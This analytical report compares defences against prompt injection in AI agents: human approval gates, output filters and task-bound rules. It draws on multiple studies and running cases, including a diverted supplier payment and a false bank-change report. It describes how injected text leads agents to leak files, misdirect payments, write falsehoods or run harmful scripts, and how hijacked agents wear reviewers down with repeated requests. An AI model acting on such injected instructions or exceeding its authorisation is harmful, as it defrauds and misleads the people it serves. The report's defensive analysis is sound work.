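A common argument against approval gates is that people gradually stop reading the requests. It has four premises:

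1. Almost all requests are harmless.
2. Reading each request takes effort, and the right answer is nearly always yes.
3. People therefore learn to approve requests without reading them properly.
4. When a harmful request arrives, it looks much like the others.

If these are true, a gate keeps interrupting people long after it has stopped protecting them.

The first premise is plausible for most offices and consistent with the high acceptance rates. On the second, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One complained that approvals defeat the purpose of working faster because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

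Surveys and behaviour both support the third premise. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In Anthropic's study, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Players in the game also missed more threats towards the end of a run, although they may have been rushing because of the clock.

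The fourth premise is true of only some attacks. Players caught most commands that looked destructive, and 76.6% of the practitioners said they were more careful with requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. The Harlow Paper payment is harder to catch because the fraudulent request has the same fields as every genuine one.

Habit explains only part of the problem, however. The testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before the study's prompts could have tired them. Some may have brought the habit from their own work, but others probably didn't understand the command or didn't expect a threat. A remedy that only reduced fatigue might therefore raise detection only from 5% to 17%.

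Managers can at least look for signs of reviewer fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and moving reviewers between tasks before their attention fades.

### Four ways to improve approvals

An office could set rules in advance so that staff have to approve only unusual calls. In Yan's study, some participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but also reduced the share of unrequested actions that people stopped, from about 60% to 40%.

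The rules caused little of this loss. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Fewer prompts didn't make these participants more careful. The evidence against the approach is limited, though, because the study simulated a single day in a few minutes, which is too short to show the benefits of less fatigue over months.

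Users who tire of approval prompts may also turn off too many of them. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, describes how frequent prompts stall the agent, while users who approve everything risk losing their data.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better display helps approvers. One group saw an ordinary prompt, and a second also saw the exact arguments. A third saw the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The last group saw the same facts as the third, organised around a statement of the action's overall effect. In the auditor example, this preview showed that the agent was about to send an attachment that came from raw invoice rows.

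| Display | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Preview of effects | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw the preview made fewer than half as many bad approvals as those who saw the ordinary prompt, but they rejected a few more harmless requests and took twice as long. Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The further gain from organising those facts could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. The preview also didn't help when a violation depended on several linked steps. In those cases, people made 7 bad approvals out of 30 with either the preview or the full log.

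Software can act on some of this information without human approval. When Hossain and colleagues allowed the system behind the preview to block calls automatically, completed violations fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs of a small Llama model. Completed ordinary tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120.

**Limits on requests.** A gate could stop a task after, say, three requests and ask a supervisor to review the whole job. An agent under an attacker's control could then not keep asking until somebody gives in. For the clerk who misses 10% of bad requests, a limit of three would reduce the chance of at least one miss from 65% to 27%. However, a legitimate job that needs a fourth approval would have to wait for the supervisor.

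*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so an attacker could exhaust it by sending a flood of approval requests. Its results on fatigue and flooding come from a model of a reviewer, and no study here measured such a limit in real reviewers. Google DeepMind also expects attacks that deliberately tire reviewers or hide behind harmless-looking summaries, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

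In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which uses a classifier to handle routine approvals, the default for Claude Code on most of its subscription plans. It did so partly because people approved nearly everything or turned the checks off, and partly so that agents could work for hours without waiting. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans completed about 25% more code contributions, although keener users may also have been more likely to adopt it.

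The main safety argument rests on a direct comparison of the classifier and the testers on the study's 1,053 dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 937 (89%), and the testers blocked 143. Testers approved 800 of the commands the classifier blocked. They caught only 6 that it allowed, so having them review everything it let through would have raised detection by only about half a percentage point.

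Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose their own mode and may use the two modes for different work.

The classifier did better than inattentive people, but these results don't show that it would do better than attentive ones. Anthropic wrote in an earlier post that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The dangerous commands in the comparison were also recognisable without further context, unlike the attacker's account number.

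### What 50 approvals a day would cost

Suppose the accounts assistant makes 50 calls a day that need approval. Participants in Yan's study spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At that speed, 50 approvals would take less than 7 minutes. At the median times from Hossain and colleagues, they would take about 14 minutes with the ordinary prompt and 28 minutes with the preview.

These times don't include looking anything up. If five of the 50 tool calls are payments to new accounts, and each requires a five-minute phone call to the supplier, the office spends another 25 minutes. With previews, the total is then nearly an hour a day, not counting the time the clerk needs to return to other work after each interruption.

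Because the assistant can't act alone, it may spend more time waiting for approval than the clerk spends reviewing. If the clerk takes ten minutes on average to notice a request, and the assistant handles one job at a time, 50 approvals add more than eight hours of waiting. The assistant could start another job while it waits, or collect the day's payments for the clerk to approve together. Collecting them interrupts the clerk less often, but a long list of similar payments is easy to approve without reading.

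### Is human authorisation essential?

Sarginson's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* (2026) takes the position in its title. Wang and colleagues, who counted the gates in 21 production systems, give a detailed argument for a similar view. They argue that a person can state what is allowed, whereas a model, however intelligent, has to guess because a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants. An attacker may also be able to hijack a model that acts as a judge.

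Wang and colleagues also point out that, as of April 2026, no system in their sample relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Anthropic's decision four months later weakens this point, although auto mode still falls back on a person. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that frequent approvals cause fatigue but still credit human approval with strong security guarantees. The user studies contradict this, and an approval gate cannot ensure that the person who clicked the button understood the request.

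TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from its coverage of the Black Hat security conference, takes the opposing view, pointing out that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands. The arithmetic supports this concern. A company with 1,000 agents, each making 50 gated calls a day, would need about 14 full-time reviewers at 8 seconds a decision and 58 at the speed people managed with the preview.

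The case for human authorisation is strongest when a decision depends on what the user wants or on a fact the software can't check, but it doesn't justify a prompt for every command. On current evidence, the accounts office would do better to automate routine decisions and give a clerk enough time and information to examine the few that remain, such as payments to new accounts.

### The four cases

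A clerk has a good chance of stopping the email with the payroll file (case 1) if the request shows the attachment and the recipient. But in the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants with the best of the four displays still approved 7 of 40 violations that were visible in the request itself.

A malformed payment call (case 2) should never reach the clerk, because a schema can reject it without anyone having to review it. If one does get through, the clerk could fill in the missing account number, but would first have to find the right one.

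The diverted payment (case 3) looks normal in an approval request. The request shows the right supplier, the right amount and an eight-digit account number, and few clerks have memorized their suppliers' account numbers. Comparing the number with the invoice doesn't help, because the attacker's number may be on the invoice. The clerk has to check the supplier records and, if the account is new, call Harlow Paper on a known phone number. A clerk who spends eight seconds on the request won't have time for these checks and will approve the payment. A preview could help by stating that the office has never paid this account.

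The false statement that Harlow Paper has changed banks (case 4) may not trigger the gate, since saving a report is not a severe action. Even if the clerk reads the report, nothing in the statement looks wrong, so only someone who already knows the facts or asks Harlow Paper can correct it.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how often people notice when a compromised agent deceives them. They had 303 people work with such agents on tasks such as ranking job candidates, writing a medical report and choosing transport at prices the agent had inflated. Afterwards, participants reported whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only 8.6% had noticed something after a general warning at the start. The rate rose to 20% with a constant reminder and 25% with an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious. Technical experts did no better than other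 participants.

The accounts clerk has even less reason to be suspicious, because the false statement about Harlow Paper's bank matches the payment request the clerk just approved.

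## The three defences on the same tests, alone and combined

A filter that stops 95% of attacks in one study may be no better than a human reviewer who stops 75% of bad requests in another, because the attacks, models and tasks differ. In November 2026, Aljumaily and colleagues published a study that put filters, fixed rules and human approval through the same tests, although they only simulated the human approval.

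The tests consist of 13 tasks for an agent with 12 tools. Five of the tools read data, and seven act on the world, for example by sending email, deleting files or changing a setting on industrial equipment. The same program scores every run by checking whether the agent did anything that the user's request had not authorised. It ignores the defence's own decisions, so a defence can change its score only by changing what the agent does.

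### Results with two real models

Aljumaily and colleagues ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, through 156 attacks and 78 ordinary runs with each defence.

| Defence | 7B: attack success | 7B: benign completion | 1.5B: attack success | 1.5B: benign completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 99% | 66% | 50% |
| Prompt warning | 55% | 100% | 65% | 59% |
| Prompt warning and spotlighting | 40% | 100% | 42% | 54% |
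| Spotlighting and detector | 0% | 100% | 10% | 37% |
| Tool allow-list | 67% | 99% | 42% | 78% |
| Simple argument checks | 21% | 100% | 10% | 73% |
| Hardened argument checks | 22% | 95% | 9% | 68% |
| Task-bound rules | 8% | 99% | 1% | 71% |
| Task-bound rules, spotlighting and detector | 0% | 100% | 0% | 44% |

The prompt warning instructs the model to ignore instructions in outside text, and spotlighting marks that text so the model can recognise it. The detector is a result filter that uses the same model as the agent. The allow-list, argument checks and task-bound rules are ordinary code. The argument checks restrict argument values as well as which tools the agent can call. The task-bound rules permit only what the request authorises and prevent confidential data from leaking.

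With the 7B model, the filter did best. Spotlighting and the detector together stopped every attack without reducing the number of completed tasks. The tool allow-list helped much less because many attacks used a tool that the task needed.

With the 1.5B model, the filter let through 10% of attacks, and the task-bound rules let through 1%. Benign completion fell from 50% to 37% with the filter, although with 78 runs that drop could be noise, and rose to 71% with the rules. Without the rules, the model made unauthorised calls in 40% of runs with no attacker. The rules blocked those calls too, so restricting an error-prone agent can also make it more useful.

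For both models, every attack that got past the task-bound rules was on the same task, the status report on pressure. Each task had 12 attacks. On this task, all 12 worked against the 7B model and 2 worked against the 1.5B model.

### Why the false report gets past the rules

Aljumaily and colleagues also tested the rules without a model. They collected 33 attack variants that would do harm if executed, some of which disguise a forbidden value, and counted how many each set of rules admitted. The tool allow-list admitted 27, the simple argument checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the task-bound rules 1.

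The simple and hardened checks looked equally good in the real runs because the models never varied a value to get past a check. In simulation, an attacker who did so and had 25 attempts succeeded in 85% of campaigns against the simple checks and 31% against the hardened ones, a difference that testing with fixed attacks would not have revealed.

Each stricter level further limits which tools, recipients and files the agent can use, but a false report on pressure uses the same tool and file as a true one. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that more argument checking cannot reduce the remaining failures, which also include permitted emails with a harmful link in the body.

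The tests also simulated the worst case, a model entirely under the attacker's control. With the task-bound rules in place, this model succeeded in 23% of runs, and the average harm was 0.69 on a scale of 0 to 10, compared with 10 without a defence. That low score depends on rating severity by tool, so writing a file counts as 3 whatever the file contains. If a false safety report counted as 8, the average would be about 1.8. The rules also permit exactly what the scoring program treats as authorised, so their success against the other attacks partly follows from the design.

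The detector stopped the false pressure reports with the 7B model, but the attacker's text in this test included an instruction to write the falsehood, which gave the detector something to recognise. The Harlow Paper email might not contain such an instruction, so this result may not contradict the idea that filters miss semantic manipulation.

### The simulated reviewer

No person took part in the approval tests. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed a reviewer who starts out catching 90% of bad calls and catches fewer as harmless requests and repeated attempts pile up. These are the simulated results against a model under the attacker's control:

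| Set-up | Attack success | Average harm (0–10) | Approvals per ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-bound rules alone | 23% | 0.69 | 0 |
| The same, with approval of severe actions | 23% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| The same, with approval of lesser actions after untrusted text | 9% | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Tool allow-list with both kinds of approval | 75% | 5.92 | 0.57 |
| Both kinds of approval, no rules | 100% | 10.00 | 0.60 |

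Adding human approval of severe actions to the task-bound rules gave the reviewer more work but stopped no more attacks, because the rules had already blocked every severe one. Taint tracking made approval useful by sending the reviewer calls whose safety the rules could not determine, such as a report written after the agent had read a stranger's text.

Without rules, severe actions occurred in every run despite human approval, because a hijacked agent can keep submitting requests until the reviewer makes a mistake. An approval budget limits this by refusing every request after a fixed number in each job. Still without rules, a budget of one cut severe actions to 17% of runs but lowered ordinary completion from 99.5% to 95.4%. With a budget of two, completion hardly changed, but severe actions occurred in 37% of runs. Adding a budget of one to the task-bound rules and taint tracking reduced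 average harm from 0.24 to 0.04.

The simulated reviewer is much better than the real ones in the user studies, who stopped between 14% and 76% of bad requests. More importantly, the simulation gives it the right answer, so it errs only when it slips. The gain from taint tracking comes from catching false reports, and a real clerk who reads that the pressure is normal, or that Harlow Paper has changed banks, may have no way to tell that the report is false. The simulation supports putting fixed rules first and capping requests, but its estimate of how well people catch false content is probably far too high.

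The simulation also assumed that repeated attempts wear down every prompt warning and detector until attacks succeed 100% of the time. Using the measured rates, Aljumaily and colleagues estimated how often an attacker who picks the best available kind of attack would succeed within ten attempts. For the 7B and 1.5B models respectively, the estimates were 85% and 91% against the prompt warning, but only 0% and 38% against spotlighting with the detector. These estimates contradict the assumption for the detector, at least with fixed attacks. Nobody rewrote an attack to get past this detector, and adaptive attackers have beaten many others. The real runs also provide no evidence about larger commercial models.

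### Approvals that an attacker cannot forge

Rules can stop some semantic manipulation if they consult a trusted record. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this in network maintenance, where an agent reads a ticket or log and chooses one tool. In 80 of the 130 invented scenarios, the text contains an attack, often a false claim that somebody has already approved a change. Another ten contain a change with genuine approval. Three open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, ran every scenario, which gave 240 runs with attacks and 30 with approved changes.

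| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Useful actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 18.3% | 77.5% | Not tested |
| Two-pass judge | 10.0% | 84.6% | Not tested |
| Static allow-list | 5.0% | 94.2% | 0% |
| Gate that checks approval records | 0% | 99.2% | 100% |

The two-pass judge is an action filter. In a second call, the same model receives the user's task and the proposed action but not the ticket. The rate of unsafe actions ranged from 0% with Llama3.1-8B to 28.8% with Qwen2.5-7B.

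The static allow-list always blocks the configuration tool. It looks better than the judge on the attack scenarios alone, but it also blocked all 30 legitimate changes. It did not stop the 12 attacks that sought confidential network details, because those used a different tool. Considering only dangerous changes would have missed this failure.

The gate permits a change only if a separate record shows that somebody approved it for that device, with that exact content and at that time. A false approval in a ticket has no effect on the record. Shayoni and colleagues also tried 90 calls whose records did not match the proposed change, and the gate blocked them all. The gate would fail if the records were out of date or if an attacker could edit them.

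The column of useful actions overstates how well the blocking defences performed. After blocking a call, the software substituted a safe step such as fetching logs, and the scoring usually counted that as useful. A score of 99.2% means that the agent nearly always did something sensible, whether or not it solved the fault.

### A policy on a live machine

*LivePI* tests agents on a real virtual machine with working email, chat accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet, instead of simulated tools. The success rate of its 169 attacks ranged from 10.7% against Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Success depended more on the route than on the model. Email attacks succeeded at most 20% of the time, whereas attacks through group chat messages succeeded every time against all five models. The agent's software labelled messages from other group members as coming from the user, so even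 a model that applied the ranking of sources perfectly would have ranked them too high.

The defence has two layers. A pattern matcher looks for suspicious text before the model reads it, and a policy then marks each proposed call as allow, review or block. The decision depends on the tool, its arguments, the matcher's findings and whether the agent has already accessed sensitive data. If several rules apply, the strictest one is used. With GPT-5.3-Codex, attack success fell from 27.2% to zero. Across 123 ordinary tasks, the policy sent 8 of 899 calls to a person and blocked one.

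An interruption rate of 1% would be excellent in an office, but an agent that handled payments all day would trigger far more reviews. Seven of the rules cover the kinds of resource that the attacks targeted, and most tools in the ordinary tasks fell outside those rules. Attacks also count as stopped once they reach a person, so the figure of zero successful attacks assumes that the person says no.

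### Where the studies agree and differ

Two of the studies used Qwen2.5-7B, and their results for the weaker defences are close. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 86% of the time in Aljumaily et al. and 96% in Shayoni et al. A prompt warning reduced this to 55% and 64%, and spotlighting to 40% and 49%. Both studies found that rules based only on tools are too coarse and that language-model filters work much better with some models than with others.

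Results differ on how well Qwen2.5-7B can act as its own filter. It stopped every attack as a detector but missed more than a quarter as a judge. The most likely reason is that the detector read the attacker's text, which contained an instruction, while the judge saw only a proposed change that might have been legitimate. This is a guess, because the attacks also differed.

All three studies report rates near zero for rules that fit the task, but in each one the researchers who wrote the rules also knew the tests. The results are good evidence that correct rules work, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary office will write correct ones. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, giving each rule a 20% chance of being missing raised average harm under the task-bound rules from 0.69 to 1.62. Adding human review of tainted actions reduced it only to 0.80.

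Restrictions also cost more when a task cannot be planned in advance. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) compares ten defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent discovers as it works. Some of the results with GPT-4o-mini were:

| Defence | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility | AgentDyn: attack success |
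|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 15.8% | 65.0% | 16.1% |
| Trained detector | 44.2% | 3.9% | 30.0% | 3.8% |
| Tool filter | 66.7% | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 40.9% | 0.1% | 25.3% | 0.1% |
| SARA | 66.7% | 0.1% | 56.0% | 0.2% |

SARA, the paper's own system, lets outside text suggest an action, but before any consequential call it checks that the user's request or earlier authorised steps support the goal and each argument. The tool filter reduced utility by 6 points on AgentDojo and by 21 on AgentDyn, where the right tools are harder to predict.

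The utility lost to a tool filter also depends heavily on the model that chooses the tools. With GPT-4o on 76 AgentDojo tasks, *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports no loss (69.7% utility with the filter and 67.1% without) and 6.5% attack success. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on AgentDyn, utility fell from 79% to 24%. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns a written policy into checks on each call, lost 8.3 points on its test suite and let no attack reach its goal, while the tool filter lost 20.8 points on the same suite and let through 11.8% of attacks. The tool filter selects tools only once per task, so a tool it removes by mistake stays unavailable.

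### Side by side

The ranges below combine tests with different models, tasks and attacks. They show how much each defence's results can vary, but overlapping ranges do not mean that two defences are equally good.

| Defence | Capability lost | Safety gained | Running cost | Semantic manipulation that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filtering | From almost none to 48 points of benign utility | Attack success often 10% or less with fixed attacks, but much higher with adaptive ones | Extra model calls, delay and false alarms | False facts that come without an instruction |
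| Schema-constrained calls | Usually little for a schema, 0 to 8 points for well-fitted rules, 7 to 40 for CaMeL's fixed plans | A schema stops only malformed calls; rules that fit the task leave 0 to 8% of attacks | Little computing for simple rules, but people must write and update them | Wrong values from a permitted source, and false free text |
| Human approval | Few tasks but much autonomy; reviewers also reject about 8 to 14% of harmless requests | Reviewers stop 14 to 76% of bad requests | 8 to 39 seconds per request, plus waiting and outside checks | Anything that looks normal, unless the reviewer consults another source |

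*ToolFence* (2026) explains why filters can't catch the attacks they miss just by being stricter. When an attack is mixed into legitimate content, a strict filter removes useful material, while a lenient one leaves the attack in place.

### What combining them adds

It is tempting to multiply the miss rates. If a filter misses 13.5% of attacks and a clerk misses 31%, together they should miss about 4%. That holds only if the two tend to miss different attacks. Suppose 90% of attacks are injected commands and 10% are false account numbers, with these invented miss rates:

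```
                      filter    clerk    both
injected commands       5%       25%     1.25%
false account numbers  90%       85%     76.5%

all attacks = 0.9 x 1.25% + 0.1 x 76.5% = 8.8%
```

The true rate is twice the estimate, and nearly nine in ten of the attacks that get through use false account numbers. A third layer that also misses false account numbers would hardly help, but checking the account against supplier records would, even if that check didn't stop injected commands.

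The tests of combined defences follow the same pattern. Aljumaily and colleagues found that adding spotlighting and a detector to the task-bound rules stopped the remaining real attacks, because those attacks contained instructions. In the simulation of a fully hijacked model, the addition made no difference. With the 1.5B model, it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 71% to 44%, so a filter can add little safety in the worst case and still prevent many ordinary tasks from being completed.

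SARA is a better example of layers that cover each other's gaps. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, 0.06% of attacks succeeded against the full system. The rate was 3.4% without its record of actions suggested by outside text, and 2.5% without its final check on arguments. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) combined four defences in a system of six cooperating agents and reduced the rate of successful injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. Limiting each agent's tools to its role eliminated attacks that used another agent's privileges. Cleaning the text that passed between agents reduced indirect injection by 78%.

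Layers should also fail independently. In one of Aljumaily and colleagues' simulations, the office saves the reviewer time by relying on taint tracking to flag dangerous calls, with only the hardened argument checks behind it. If the tracking fails, severe actions occur in 7.7% of runs, compared with 1.7% if severe calls always go to the reviewer, whether tainted or not.

### Three agents, three combinations

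An agent that only summarises its user's mail needs no tool that sends, deletes or pays, so the best defence is to leave those tools out. One attack in *LivePI* is meant to get a summary of the inbox sent to an outsider, which is impossible for an agent that can show text only to its user. Ordinary code should fill in each sender and date from the mail system, so that an attacker's text cannot change them. A result filter is worth having, but it should add a warning and leave the text in place, since the user might need it. Approval would be pointless because there is no action to approve. The summary could still be false or incomplete, but a link to the original email lets the user check anything important. If the user later wants the agent to send replies, the office should add an approval step that shows the recipient and the full text.

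A coding agent is harder to restrict. Xiang and colleagues describe a developer who asks why a service keeps crashing. The agent discovers during the task that the evidence is in a production log, and it must read the log to learn which files to change. A fixed plan or a complete list of permitted files would prevent it from finishing the job. They also describe a bug report in which the steps for reproducing the fault include downloading and running a script. Running it is relevant to the task, so a filter that checks for relevance may well approve it. A person may approve it too, since players of the approval game accepted more than half of the familiar commands that ran a harmful script.

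This agent's main protection should be an isolated environment that contains no passwords or customer data and can reach only approved network addresses, so that a harmful script has little to steal. Reading the text is not enough. In the repository attacks in *LivePI*, the harmful behaviour was in code that ran during installation, and all four attacks succeeded against four of the five models. The agent can work without interruption inside the isolated environment, but an action filter should check anything that reaches outside it, since Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its testers did. People should approve access to production and review the finished change before it goes live, looking for evidence about the particular bug, though a plausible patch with a hidden weakness could still pass.

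The accounts assistant does repetitive work in which mistakes are costly, so fixed rules suit it. A schema should require every payment field and let the model report a missing value. An argument policy should permit automatic payment only to accounts on the verified supplier list, and only if the amount matches a purchase order. The amount needs its own check because a payment to the right recipient can still be for the wrong sum. Xiang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for some flowers. The agent looks up the price online, where an attacker has planted text that makes it enter a larger amount. A rule that checked only the recipient would allow this payment.

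Payments to new or changed accounts should go to a clerk, who phones the supplier on a known number. It would be a mistake here to require approval whenever the agent has read untrusted text, as the simulation did, because every invoice comes from outside, so every payment would need approval. An approval budget would stop a hijacked assistant from wearing the clerk down with repeated requests. A result filter can also run, mainly to catch injected instructions about payroll and similar matters, but the office should not rely on it to protect payments.

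This leaves the false report that Harlow Paper has changed banks. If the office requires the phone call before every change to the supplier list, the false report wastes somebody's time but cannot redirect the next payment. The report should also keep claims made in emails separate from facts in the office's own records. False statements about other matters, such as a disputed charge, may still mislead whoever reads them.

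### Better models or tighter systems?

Researchers disagree about whether to put more effort into making models resist injection or into building systems that limit what a hijacked model can do.

The models themselves have recently become more resistant to attack. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for an agent that operates a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases. In July, 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's computer-use test. The tests may not match exactly, but the difference is large. A customer gets this improvement by switching models, without writing any rules.

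Supporters of robustness training also object to system-level defences on practical grounds. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that these defences often need substantial engineering and may not carry over from one environment to another, and *ReasAlign* (2026) adds that complicated policies make agents much more expensive to deploy. The losses on AgentDyn support these objections. An added component also does not always stop more attacks than the model's own resistance. On the tasks in *INFUSE* where agents were most vulnerable, about 44% of attacks succeeded with either of two ready-made guard models, compared with 14% when the agent received a repeated instruction. For free text such as a summary, the model's resistance may be the only defence available, because no rule can check every sentence.

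One argument for tighter systems is that even at a success rate of 0.54%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts can expect about five successes. Aljumaily and colleagues argue that a fixed rule gives a different kind of assurance, since the developer can list what it permits without knowing how the model will behave. *AgentSys* (2026) claims that models that are better at following instructions are also more susceptible to injection. This is not true in general, given how much the newest models have improved, but training can backfire. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. *ReasAlign*, itself a training method, criticises earlier ones for teaching models to reject every outside instruction,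 including helpful ones.

The companies and security researchers working on the problem don't consider it solved either. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes in its optimistic article on Opus 5. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Ariel Fogel of the security organisation OWASP calling it an "unresolved problem" in June. Customers also find it hard to compare models. VentureBeat examined the developers' safety documents from the spring of 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of agent, OpenAI for only one (using known attacks), and Google for none.

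Much of the disagreement is about emphasis. *SecOPD* (2026) presents another training method but still recommends that developers use filters, limits on actions, monitoring and minimal access to tools. Xiang and colleagues, who favour system design, accept that some security decisions need a model's judgement but propose narrowing it. The model would see only a structured description of a proposed change and decide only whether the user's task justifies it, which is much easier than resisting any text on any subject. They also ask whether a model that spots and ignores a malicious instruction in a document should still believe the rest of the document, a question that robustness alone does not settle.

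Which defence to invest in depends on who is investing. A finance office cannot retrain a commercial model, but it can maintain a supplier list that will protect its payments whichever model it uses. A model developer can make every customer's agent harder to hijack at once, though it cannot know all their suppliers. The office should assume that the model will sometimes fail and build its payment rules first. A more robust model is probably the better purchase for the mail summariser, which outputs only prose.
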